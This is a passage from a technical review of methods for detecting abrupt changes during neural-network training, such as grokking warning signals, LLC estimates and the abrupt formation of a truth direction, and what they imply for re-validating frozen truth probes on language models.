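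*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated the LLC for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU. Pythia's developers released 154 checkpoints from each training run, so estimating the LLC at all of them would take roughly 540 GPU-hours for that model. Someone using the LLC as an alarm could check less often, but would learn of each change later.

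The curves rose smoothly, without plateaus, in all but the three smallest models, so the boundary rule would not trigger on the larger ones. However, the curves are a poor test for induction heads because they begin at step 2,000, which is about 4 billion tokens at Pythia's 2 million tokens per step. If the heads formed in the range Olsson and colleagues observed, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, most of the change had already happened by then. The smoothness is more relevant to later training, where studies of full pretraining runs disagree about how common sudden changes are.

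Urdshals and colleagues checked their LLC estimates against how coarsely they could round a model's weights before its loss rose by 0.5. The relationship was nearly linear over much of training (R² of at least 0.98). This supports the LLC as a measure of overall complexity, but it is weak evidence that the LLC would work as an alarm, because both quantities rise during training and could correlate strongly without changing suddenly at the same times. Urdshals and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimates are sensitive to nβ and unrealistically low, in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters.

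Susceptibilities, a related measurement, use the same kind of sampling. For a component C and a token y that follows a text x,

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

where φ_C measures how much changes in C alone raise the loss, ℓ_xy is the loss on that token and L is the average loss. The covariance is over the sampled weights. It estimates how the component would respond if the token had slightly more weight in the training data. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model and found 510 clusters of tokens with interpretable patterns. The clusters remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Each measurement needs the loss on every token of interest at every sampled set of weights, in addition to the cost of the sampling.

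Earlier evidence was mostly correlational, but *Patterning* (2026) used an intervention. It used susceptibilities to find the tokens that most strongly engage the induction circuit, then raised or lowered their weight in training to influence how the circuit formed. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applied susceptibilities to reward models (models that score other models' outputs), including one with 9 billion parameters.

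### Problems with local sampling at a billion parameters

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested whether Langevin samples stay close enough to the checkpoint to describe it, using four checkpoints of a Pythia model with about a billion parameters. With a standard step size of 0.00001, noise alone moves each weight by about √(160 × 0.00001) = 0.04 over 160 steps. The weights moved about three times their typical size from their starting values. None of the 48 chains finished in the region where the model's predictions were nearly unchanged. A true LLC cannot be negative, but the estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 conditions because the gradient steps had fine-tuned the model on the sampled data and lowered its loss.

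When Ji and colleagues made the pull strong enough to keep the samples in the region, it overwhelmed the loss term, and the samples no longer contained information about the landscape. Urdshals and colleagues used a sampler that rescales the steps for each weight, so this result may not apply fully to their estimates. Ji and colleagues also did not test the 3-million-parameter model, where the boundaries line up with known changes.

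Their alternative perturbs one attention head or MLP block at a time and accepts only weights that preserve the predictions. Within that region the loss was almost exactly quadratic, and the LLC estimate was close to

½ Σ sμ_i / (1 + sμ_i)

where μ_i is the curvature in direction i and s combines the sampling temperature with the size of the region. With s = 100, a direction with curvature 0.01 contributes 0.25 and one with curvature 0.0001 contributes about 0.005. Raising s to 10,000 increases the second contribution to 0.25. The estimate is a count of directions above an adjustable threshold, and in this model the count kept growing as s increased. At this scale, then, a properly local estimate contained little beyond curvature, although it used the curvature in all directions rather than only the steepest ones that dominate the Hessian statistics.

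Ji and colleagues also tested whether such measurements change when the model's mechanisms do. They studied how the model matches closing brackets to opening ones, and measured the importance of each of 144 heads and MLP blocks by how much removing it changed the model's predictions. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's total curvature had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced the component's own importance with the median over all components. Curvature mostly followed a trend across the whole model, so it is a poor guide to which component changed.

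The comparison most relevant to re-validation used a linear probe that estimated the distance back to the last unmatched opening bracket. The share of variance that the probe explained rose from 0.034 to 0.684 during training. After adjusting for loss, weight size and training step, the ordinary Langevin estimate had a correlation of 0.46 with the probe's score over training as a whole. However, a trigger has to work from changes between checkpoints, and the correlation of the changes between neighbouring checkpoints, mostly 1,000 steps apart, was 0.02. The local measurements did no better, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.04. The model learned bracket matching gradually, so this did not test an abrupt transition. The score also measures how readable the distance was at each checkpoint, not whether a frozen probe still worked.

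## Experiments on warning signals before grokking and before abrupt changes in fine-tuning

Grokking is convenient for testing early warnings because the late rise in test accuracy is easy to date. Researchers can train the same small network from many random seeds and count how many steps before each rise a signal crossed its threshold. To judge whether the signal could serve as a trigger, they also need to know whether the threshold was fixed in advance, how often the signal crosses it when no transition follows, and how well a frozen probe performs before and after the transition.

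The older way to track progress towards grokking requires knowing how the network solves the task. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, credit Nanda and colleagues with working out in 2023 how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo a prime. The network represents each number by sines and cosines, treating it as an angle on a circle, and combines two numbers with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Nanda and colleagues divided training into memorization, formation of this circuit, and a cleanup phase. Once researchers know the circuit, they can measure its growth while test accuracy is still flat. No comparable description exists of how a large language model represents truth, so only signals that work without one are useful here.

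### Sensitivity to the order of updates

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, used a signal that depends on the curvature of the loss. Starting from the current weights, take a gradient step on a batch of data A and then one on a batch B. Then return to the start and take the two steps in the opposite order. If the end points are θ_AB and θ_BA, the commutator defect is

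D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ ‖ηg_B‖)

where g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting weights and η is the step size. If the loss has no curvature, the order makes no difference and D is zero. The alarm goes off when D exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value, which is the median of the first three measurements.

The networks were transformers with about 290,000 parameters, trained on six kinds of arithmetic modulo 97. They grokked four of the tasks. In all 12 runs on those tasks, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90 per cent, with an average of 1,117. The networks never grokked the other two tasks, but D still grew to 30 to 50 times its early value, well past the tenfold condition. In the grokking runs it eventually grew at least 513-fold, so a higher threshold would separate the two groups. But Xu notes that their curves overlap early in training, when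 a warning would be most useful.

D can also rise because the gradients shrink. For small steps, its numerator is approximately η²‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖, where H_A and H_B are the matrices of second derivatives for the two batches. Each term of the numerator contains one gradient, but the denominator multiplies the two together, so D grows tenfold if both gradients shrink tenfold and the curvature stays the same. Gradients usually shrink as a network finishes memorizing its training data, so some of the rise in D may be unrelated to the coming generalization.

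Xu describes the curvature as transverse, meaning that θ_AB − θ_BA points almost entirely away from the main directions in which the weights move during training. A random vector would do the same, because in a space of 290,000 dimensions it has only about 1 per cent of its length inside any given 24-dimensional subspace. The measured vectors had roughly two to three times as much, so they were slightly more aligned with the path of the weights than random vectors would be.

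*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) then applied the same rule, with unchanged thresholds, to two new tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it tracks how many brackets are open. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked, and the rule detected no onset in the other. For Dyck, the paper reports both 14 and 15 successes out of 15. At the slowest learning rates, the alarm came within the first 3 to 5 per cent of the time to grokking, which Xu presents as an advance warning of 95 per cent or more.

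But an alarm that early is little help in predicting when grokking will happen. In three Dyck runs with a learning rate of 0.001, it went off at step 200 every time, while grokking came at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Xu also fits the lead time as a power of the grokking time and gets exponents between 1.13 and 1.27 across the three families of tasks. An exponent above 1 means that the lead time is a larger fraction of the grokking time in slower runs, but an alarm that went off at a fixed step would produce the same pattern. If that step were 1,000, the lead time would be 1,000 steps for a run that groks at step 2,000 and 99,000 for one that groks at step 100,000, which gives an exponent of 1.17.

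The lead time also depends heavily on how grokking is dated. In the figures above, grokking starts when test accuracy stays at 98 per cent or more for three measurements in a row. Elsewhere in the same paper, Xu counts from the first time test accuracy reaches 95 per cent, and the average lead in those three Dyck runs drops from about 4,700 steps to 800.

Six control runs without weight decay never grokked, and Xu counts this as zero false positives. But a false positive is an alarm in a run that does not grok, so the count should be how many of the six crossed the threshold. The two arithmetic tasks that never led to grokking are better evidence, and they suggest that false alarms would be common.

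### The separation of classes

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, looked at activations instead of weights. The signal is the ratio

ILDR = (mean squared distance between class centres) / (mean squared distance of examples from their own class centre)

In modular arithmetic, a class is the set of all inputs with the same answer. Golwala computed the ratio on held-out examples, using the activations just before the output layer. As the network begins to generalize, held-out inputs with the same answer cluster and the ratio rises.

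The alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose this threshold using one seed set aside for the purpose, then kept it for every experiment. Over eight seeds of multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before test accuracy passed 95 per cent, with a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of 250. An alarm based on the size of the weights came 450 steps too late on average. Other tasks had one seed each, and their lead times ranged from 400 steps for addition to 14,800 for composing permutations of five objects.

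The lead disappeared when the network had more training data. With 40 per cent of all possible inputs in the training set, the alarm came 500 steps after grokking, and with 50 per cent it came at the same time as grokking. Golwala's explanation is that clustering and generalization happen almost together when data are plentiful. A simpler possible explanation is that the rule takes its baseline at step 3,000 and cannot give an alarm before then, while those two networks grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100. Choosing a suitable baseline requires some idea of when the transition will come.

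All the networks that Golwala trained without intervention grokked, so the experiments give no false-alarm rate. In one intervention, Golwala cut the learning rate to a tenth for 500 steps after the alarm, and two of three networks then failed to grok within 20,000 steps, so grokking was not yet inevitable when the alarm occurred. The alarm also predicted the timing of grokking poorly. Across five seeds, test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7 to 99 per cent.

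Computing the same ratio for a truth probe, with true and false statements as the two classes, would require labelled statements, and anyone who has those can test the frozen probe on them directly. The ratio would also miss drift by rotation. In the earlier example, the centres of the true and false statements are 3 units apart and the noise has standard deviation 1. If there are only two activations, the ratio is 9/2 = 4.5, and it stays at 4.5 after a quarter turn that lowers the frozen probe's AUC from 0.98 to 0.50.

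### Spectral entropy

A signal that needs no labels would be more useful as a trigger. Truong and colleagues record the activations for 512 inputs and find their principal directions, the perpendicular directions that account for the variance one after another. If p_k is the share of the total variance along direction k, and there are d activations, the normalized spectral entropy is

H = −(Σ p_k log p_k) / log d

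It equals 1 when the variance is spread evenly over all d directions and 0 when it lies along one direction. With 128 activations, a value of 0.78 corresponds to an even spread over about 44 directions, and 0.61 to about 19. A one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 97 from 20 per cent of the possible inputs had a value of roughly 0.78 at the start of training and 0.61 at grokking.

Truong and colleagues define the collapse as the first time H falls by more than 0.05 within five measurements, or about 1,000 training steps. The collapse preceded grokking in all ten seeds, by an average of 1,020 steps. The runs took an average of 14,360 steps to grok.

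They also propose a fixed critical threshold of 0.609. This is the average entropy at the moment of grokking in the same ten runs, so they could only have calculated it after those runs grokked. Their statement that every run falls below 0.609 before grokking is also hard to reconcile with the results. Entropy was as high as 0.654 in individual runs when they grokked, and in a repeat with five seeds, three runs were still above 0.609 at that point.

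The evidence is weaker outside modular arithmetic. On permutations, the collapse rule gave a warning in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the rule's 1,000-step window, which is long for runs that grokked after about 4,400 steps. Falling entropy also gave a false alarm for generalization in a multilayer perceptron, a network without attention, that they trained on arithmetic modulo 41. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps.

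Their forecast of the time remaining until grokking has a reported error of about 4 per cent, but that figure is for forecasts made immediately before grokking. Their 95 per cent interval for an individual run is about 6,000 steps either way.

### What happens to the representation around grokking

None of these experiments tested a frozen probe. Truong and colleagues came closest by measuring how well the principal directions of the activations match the sines and cosines of the correct answer. This alignment rose from about 0.25 at the end of memorization, around step 200, to about 0.62 at grokking, around step 14,000. So the network reorganized its representation over most of the run, and test accuracy jumped near the end. If that reorganization damaged a probe fitted after memorization, much of the damage could have happened before an alarm that went off 1,000 steps ahead of the jump.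 However, Truong and colleagues recalculated the principal directions at each checkpoint, so the alignment cannot show how quickly a frozen probe would have failed.

Internal change can also continue after accuracy has settled. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports that attention heads became more alike near grokking and then diverged. A measure of their similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995 and later fell to 0.88, while accuracy held steady. A probe that passed re-validation at grokking could therefore become unreliable during the later change without any sign of it in the model's accuracy.

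Like the LLC, the three signals would not detect a rotation of a linear network's activations at constant loss. The rotation does not change the shares of variance or the distances between class centres. It does not change the commutator defect either, because each gradient step in the rotated network is a rotated version of the original step, with the same length.

### A collapse of generalization that training accuracy does not show

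Most grokking experiments stop soon after test accuracy rises, but Prakash and Martin (2026) continued training past that point in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. They trained a three-layer perceptron on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps, without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at around 1 million steps and then fell to about 0.5, while training accuracy stayed perfect. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, test accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.68. Both networks remained well above chance, but monitoring only the training data would not have revealed either decline.

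Their main signal comes from WeightWatcher, an open-source tool that needs only the model's weights. It shuffles the entries of a weight matrix W and computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, where N is one of the matrix's dimensions. Random matrix theory gives an upper edge for these eigenvalues when the entries are independent and none is extreme. A correlation trap is an eigenvalue far above that edge. Because shuffling destroys any pattern in how the weights are arranged, a trap usually means that a few weights have become extremely large. In a layer of 200 by 200 weights, a single weight about 28 standard deviations from zero is enough to produce a trap.

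The digit network had no traps at 100,000 steps or at 1 million. At 10 million, it had an average of 7.5 in the first layer and one in the second. The threshold comes from theory, so it did not need tuning to these runs. But the traps appeared as the collapse began, so they can be used to detect it but give no advance warning. They are also a poor measure of its severity. With a little weight decay, the network still developed two traps in the first layer and one in the second, although test accuracy fell only slightly.

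A second WeightWatcher statistic, α, describes how quickly the unshuffled matrix's eigenvalue distribution falls off. Its ideal value is 2, according to the theory behind the tool. In the digit network, α fell below 2 just after test accuracy dropped, but in the transformer it rose above 2 during the collapse. An alarm for values below 2 would have missed the transformer's collapse, and might go off constantly in some large models. Prakash and Martin found many layers below 2 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but did not link them to any measured loss of ability.

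The collapse suggests that the choice of statements matters for re-validation. If a model's representation of truth deteriorated in a similar way, a probe might still work on statements from the training data but fail on unfamiliar ones. A test made up of widely published facts could then miss the failure.

### Signals meant for transitions in general

A trigger for truth probes would have to work on transitions other than grokking. For this purpose, Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, adapt a matrix from quantum chemistry and track its eigenvalues over a sliding window of training. From these they compute a "spectral heat capacity", which they prove gives early warning of second-order phase transitions. In a second-order transition, the state changes continuously, and the system recovers increasingly slowly from small disturbances as the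 transition approaches, which can be visible in advance. The proof does not cover other kinds of transition, such as a switch between two separate solutions like the pentagon and the hexagon in the toy network of Chen and colleagues.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) objects that Hennick and Corlouer report no lead times, no false-alarm rate and no comparison with simpler predictors. The objection carries some weight because the paper's own label-free spectral signal failed a confirmation test. The paper also examines an earlier method that predicts when induction heads form from the batch size, the length of the input texts and the statistics of word pairs. In the Pythia models, induction heads formed after the same number of tokens in all five cases it analysed. When the timing is that regular, a prediction made before training may work as well as a detector.

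### Fine-tuning

Truth probes are more likely to be in use during fine-tuning than during early training, but Xu, Golwala, and Truong and colleagues all trained small networks from scratch, and their alarm rules would not transfer directly. A 400-step fine-tuning run would end before Golwala's baseline at step 3,000 and before the entropy rule had filled its 1,000-step window. With a measurement every 100 steps, Xu's rule would use the first three measurements as its baseline and have only one or two left in which to give a warning.

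The size of the gradient is a more practical candidate, since training code often computes it anyway. A simple model, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows why it might peak before behaviour changes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common method of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. At rank 1, the addition to a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, uvᵀ. Replace the vectors with single numbers u and v, and suppose that fine-tuning has to bring their product to 1, with the loss

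L = ½(1 − uv)²

If u and v start out small and equal, the gradient is small at first because each number's gradient is multiplied by the other number. It is small again at the end because the error has nearly gone. With p = uv, the gradient's size is √(2p) × (1 − p), which peaks at p = 1/3. The peak is an early signal because most of the change in p is still to come.

The warning is short. Under gradient descent with small steps, p follows an S-shaped curve, and the time from p = 1/3, where the gradient peaks, to p = 1/2 is only 15 per cent of the time from p = 0.01 to p = 1/2. If the change took 200 steps to get from 1 per cent to halfway, the gradient would peak 30 steps before the halfway point. Recognizing the peak would take longer, because even at the halfway point the gradient is just 8 per cent below its maximum, a difference that noise between batches could easily hide. A rule that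 waited for a fall of 20 per cent would trigger when the change was about 60 per cent complete.

An abrupt change of this kind need not affect a truth probe. Suppose the adapted matrix writes directly into the running sum of activations and the probe reads the sum immediately afterwards. For an input x to that matrix, the adapter adds u(v·x) to the activations, so the probe's score changes by

(w·u)(v·x)

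where w is the probe's direction. If u is perpendicular to w, the score does not change at all, however much the model's behaviour does. In a model with 4,096 activations, two random directions have a cosine of about 0.016, so a new direction unrelated to truth would have little effect on the score unless it was very strong. If u does overlap with w, the adapter affects the probe as a new circuit would: it only misplaces the cut-off if v·x is the same for every statement, but can change the AUC if v·x varies.

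For a rank-1 adapter, researchers can calculate the direct effect on the probe at every step without detecting a transition. The calculation is incomplete if the probe reads a later layer, because the layers in between can transform what the adapter adds. It is also harder when fine-tuning changes many matrices at once. Running the labelled statements through the model at the end, as Duan recommends, works in all these cases. In a run of a few hundred steps, an early warning would be useful mainly if someone relied on the probe during fine-tuning.

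## An experiment in which a truth direction forms abruptly

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on data where telling true statements from false ones helps to predict the next token. The networks memorized the facts quickly, and a truth direction formed abruptly several thousand batches later. Of the transitions described so far, this one bears most directly on truth probes. The networks in the grokking experiments learned arithmetic, and their training did not reward telling true statements from false ones.

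### Why representing truth lowers the loss

A language model is trained to predict text, so it is not obvious why it would represent truth. Ravfogel and colleagues propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a page includes the claim that the moon landing was a hoax, a model will predict the text that follows better if it raises the probability of another false claim, such as that the Earth is flat.

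Their evidence from real text is thin. In a collection of 2,913 articles, annotators marked about 2.1 per cent of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent. But the label applies to events that an article presents as not having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as false. The result therefore shows that denials cluster within articles, and does not directly show that false claims do.

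The experiment builds the hypothesis into its training data. Each sequence has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. For example, a sequence could be "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British", with each phrase standing for one token. There are 512 subjects, and each has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a sequence are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random from the 512 attributes. Whether the first attribute is correct therefore indicates whether the second will be, and there are no differences in style that would also indicate it.

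Suppose a model has memorized every fact but ignores whether the first pair was true. Its best prediction for the last token gives the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spreads the remaining 1 − ρ over all N attributes. Its loss is then −log ρ on a true sequence and log N − log(1 − ρ) on a false one. A model that has worked out which kind of sequence it is reading has a loss of zero on true sequences and log N on false ones. Averaged over both kinds, and for large N, the difference is

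H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ, the amount of information in one true-or-false bit. It peaks at 0.69 nats when ρ = 0.5. It falls to 0.056 at ρ = 0.99, the setting for most of the experiments, and to 0.008 at ρ = 0.999.

Representing truth lowers the loss by 0.056 nats, which would be hard to see in the loss curve. The second subject is chosen at random from 512, so predicting it adds log 512, or about 6.24 nats, to the loss whatever the model learns. The reduction is therefore less than 1 per cent of the total loss on a sequence.

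### How stored facts become a truth direction

Ravfogel and colleagues analysed a simplified one-layer model to find out how a network could compute this bit. In this model, every token has its own axis, and attention averages over the tokens so far. During training, the layer learns to respond to a subject such as France by adding the stored attribute, Paris, and subtracting France. It responds to Paris by adding the matching subject, France, and subtracting Paris.

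These contributions cancel on the pair "France, Paris", but on "France, Rome" they leave Paris minus France plus Italy minus Rome. The activation vector is therefore shorter on true sequences than on false ones. A linear classifier cannot measure length directly, but the model's normalization step divides the vector by its length, which changes components that were previously the same on every sequence.

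For example, suppose that all the contributions have strength 1. At the first attribute, the layer averages over two tokens, so each of the four leftover terms has size ½. The vector also contains the current token and a marker for its position, each of size 1. Its squared length is 2 on a true sequence and 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3 on a false one. After normalization, the position marker is 1/√2, or about 0.71, on true sequences and 1/√3, or about 0.58, on false ones. A classifier that reads only this component, with a cut-off between the two values, separates them perfectly. (The paper's own formula for the gap omits the factor of ½ and so gives a larger one.)

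Theorem 2 in the paper generalizes this result. If a network with this structure has no normalization, no linear classifier can separate true from false sequences at the first attribute, however strong the stored associations are. Adding normalization makes linear separation possible if the cancellation changes the vector's length.

Without normalization, no linear classifier can separate the true pairs from the false ones. Each pair's activation is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute, so the activations for the true pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome add up to the same total as those for the false pairs France–Rome and Italy–Paris. Any linear classifier therefore gives the two sets the same total score, so it cannot place both true pairs above its cut-off and both false pairs below it.

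The shorter vector also helps the model predict. When the first pair was true, normalization enlarges the stored answer for the second subject, which raises the model's confidence in that answer.

### Memorization first, truth encoding later

In the main experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer attention-only transformer with 256 activations per token on 50,000 batches of 128 sequences. They trained every part of the model, including the embeddings and the attention pattern. During training, they fitted new logistic-regression classifiers on balanced sets to separate true from false sequences, and they averaged the results over five seeds.

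The model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches. From then on, it predicted the correct attribute on more than 99 per cent of true sequences, but it was just as confident on false ones. After about 7,500 batches, true and false sequences abruptly became linearly separable at the second subject. By then the model had seen nearly a million sequences, about 9,600 of them false. At roughly the same time, it became less confident in the memorized attribute on false sequences. Its accuracy on true sequences was already near the ceiling, so an alarm based on that measure would have missed the change.

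The trained model shares the main feature of the simplified one. Classifiers fitted just before normalization did no better than guessing, while those fitted just after it succeeded. A probe on the wrong token would also have missed most of the signal, since the AUC at the end of training was 0.91 at the second subject but only 0.57 at the first attribute.

Raising ρ delays the formation of the truth direction, as the smaller improvement in loss would suggest. The direction still formed at ρ = 0.999, but not at ρ = 1, where the training data contain no false sequences and the model learns to attend mainly to the current token. No theory yet predicts the delay. Model size had less effect above a minimum. Models with 32 activations per token never separated the classes, while those with 64 to 256 reached AUCs between 0.75 and 0.96 on up to 4,096 subjects.

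Deeper models can compute the same bit in a different place. In four of five three-layer models, the first attribute's activations encoded truth early on, and the next layer copied this information to the second subject. The fifth model did not use this route. A probe placed at a token and layer chosen from one training run could therefore detect little truth signal in another run with the same data and architecture.

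### From toy data to pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. They made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same type, then paired statements so that both were true or both were false. The models were small transformers with MLP blocks, each trained on a single relation, such as where people work. Memorization again came before linear separability in all seeds and model sizes.

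In one set of runs, the probe's accuracy, averaged over five seeds, rose early, dipped and then rose again. The curve is labelled as a one-layer model, although the paper lists depths of two, five and nine for this experiment. The early peak and the later rise might come from one feature that was temporarily harder to read during the dip, or from two different features. Newly fitted classifiers cannot distinguish these possibilities.

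Large pretrained models show some of the predicted behaviour. Llama-3 8B gave the correct final word of a statement less than a quarter of the probability after two false sentences that it did after two true ones. Shifting the activations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones raised the probability of the correct word, even after false sentences.

But an appendix on Pythia-6.9B shows little sign of an abrupt transition. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a new probe at each of 15 checkpoints to detect whether the earlier statements in a prompt were true or false. They also measured how often the model's top choice correctly completed the last statement.

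| Training step | Correct completions | AUC of newly fitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 5,000 | 44% | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 120,000 | 84% | 0.84 |
| 130,000 | 86% | 0.78 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The AUC rose gradually, starting while the model was still learning the facts. A small jump between steps 1,000 and 3,000 could have gone undetected, but most of the increase came later. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because a large model is continually trained on new facts. They also found no evidence that normalization creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up over many layers.

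The measurements are probably noisy, since the untrained network scored 0.38 when it should score about 0.5. The dip at step 130,000 may therefore be noise. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes on a Llama-3.1 8B model had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 with the trained weights. This is good evidence that training creates the structure that such probes detect.

### What this means for an early probe

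A probe fitted before a truth direction exists can only use other cues. The toy data contain none, so an early probe would score near chance and nobody would rely on it. Natural text contains many such cues. In Marks and Tegmark's plain city statements, for example, true statements tend to be more probable text. An early probe could pass its check on those statements by detecting probable text, and could keep passing after a truth direction had formed because the cue would still work.

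After an alarm at this transition, the probe's users should therefore repeat the old test, but also fit a new probe and compare it with the frozen one on statements where the cues disagree, such as negated ones. The frozen probe would still work, but the transition would have made a better one possible.

The experiment is weaker evidence that transitions break probes that already work. The classifiers were refitted throughout training, so their scores show when truth became readable but not whether its direction stayed the same afterwards.

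"True" also has a narrow meaning here, since a subject's correct attribute is the one that most often follows it in the data. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) removed this difference in frequency by training small transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, assigned the correct solution a probability of 59 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from frequency alone. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the models in the main experiments showed no preference for the correct solution, although models did prefer it to one other kind of false rule.

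Krestnikov measured outputs, not activations, but the result suggests a problem for probes. If a misconception is common and consistent in the training text, the cancellation mechanism would handle it like a stored fact, and a probe on the resulting direction would classify it as true. Such a probe would be close to the reporter that outputs what people would believe. More training doesn't reliably fix this in larger models. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that their ability to distinguish what is true from what sounds true does not improve steadily.

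### A checkpoint-by-checkpoint test

A small extension of the toy experiment could show whether transitions make truth probes stale. Training one of these models takes at most half an hour. Saving the weights every 500 batches, from the start to batch 50,000, would give 101 checkpoints. Researchers would fit a probe at each checkpoint, freeze it, and score it on held-out sequences at all later checkpoints, giving 5,050 scores per run.

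A(s, t) is the AUC at checkpoint t of a probe fitted at checkpoint s. Ravfogel and colleagues already plotted A(t, t). If a probe worked at s, comparing A(s, t) with A(t, t) helps distinguish drift from erasure.

Neuroscientists use the same design, which they call temporal generalization. They train a decoder on brain activity at one moment and test it at every other moment (*The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events*). A stable code produces a rectangular block of successful decoding, while a changing code produces success only along the diagonal (*Ensemble representations reveal distinct neural coding of visual working memory*).

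One large block of scores after batch 7,500 would mean that the truth direction stays the same once it forms, so a trigger would have nothing to detect. A band that fades with distance from the diagonal would mean that the direction drifts slowly, and regular checks would be enough. A trigger would be useful if the scores formed separate blocks, with working probes failing soon after a boundary, and if an LLC curve from the same checkpoints changed early enough to give warning. Researchers could set the alarm threshold on a separate seed, as Golwala did.

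The toy data would need to be changed, because the only known transition in them creates the truth direction, so there is no working probe beforehand for it to break. Researchers could add a second set of facts halfway through training, forcing the model to store new associations after a probe is already working. The CounterFact runs with the dip are also good candidates, because a probe frozen at the early peak would show whether the later rise uses the same direction. Runs at ρ = 0.5 would also help, because representing truth lowers the loss about 12 times as much there as at ρ = 0.99, so the LLC estimates should be more likely to detect it.

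In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) have already run a similar test on a large model, using probes that predict whether the model will solve a given problem. They fitted probes at seven pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B and tested each probe on the later checkpoints. The probe from step 200,000 had an AUC of 0.76 at its own checkpoint and 0.75 at the last. This is encouraging, but the probes are small transformers that read many layers, and they could do well partly by recognizing hard questions, which tend to stay hard throughout training.

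Another result from Liu and colleagues shows that AUC can stay almost the same when a probe's predictions become less accurate. When they added noise to the weights of one checkpoint, the model's average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. Its AUC fell only from 0.79 to 0.76. The truth-probe test should therefore also count errors at the original cut-off.

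*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compared frozen probes with refitted ones across post-training checkpoints and found that the accuracy of the frozen probes changed differently from that of the refitted ones. Those probes detect which label a prompt has attached to a name, so the result does not apply directly to truth probes.

For a larger truth-probe test, the spacing of checkpoints matters most early in training. *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) compared probes across the training of the language model BERT. Performance on many tasks had already settled by the first available trained checkpoint, at step 20,000, so the experiments needed new, earlier checkpoints. OLMo-2 1B is better suited to such a test. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 37 OLMo-2 1B checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000.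 Testing a frozen probe from each checkpoint on every later one would allow 666 comparisons.

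## What full pretraining runs show about sudden reorganization

How large models change during pretraining determines whether frozen truth probes would fail in groups or lose accuracy gradually in such a test. Checkpoints from whole training runs are public for Pythia, OLMo and a few other model families, and researchers have searched them for sudden changes. The clearest internal reorganization they have found comes very early, before a model knows many facts. Later, a model's behaviour can change abruptly with no known internal cause, and its internals can keep changing while its behaviour stays the same.

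### Breakthroughs that the total loss does not show

Many sudden improvements can add up to a smooth loss curve. Suppose a model spends 100,000 steps learning 1,000 equally useful skills one after another, each in 100 steps. The model learns each skill abruptly, but the total loss falls in almost a straight line.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to separate such improvements. It divides the change in loss between two checkpoints by training example and by direction in the space of weights. For an example x and a direction b, the main term is

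(b · gradient of the loss on x) × (b · change in the weights)

The first factor is the slope of the loss on example x along direction b, and the second is how far training moved the weights along b. A further term corrects for curvature. Adding these terms up over training gives each example a loss curve for each direction, and a clustering algorithm groups examples with similar curves. The directions are those in which the loss has the highest curvature at successive checkpoints, excluding any along which the loss did not fall overall.

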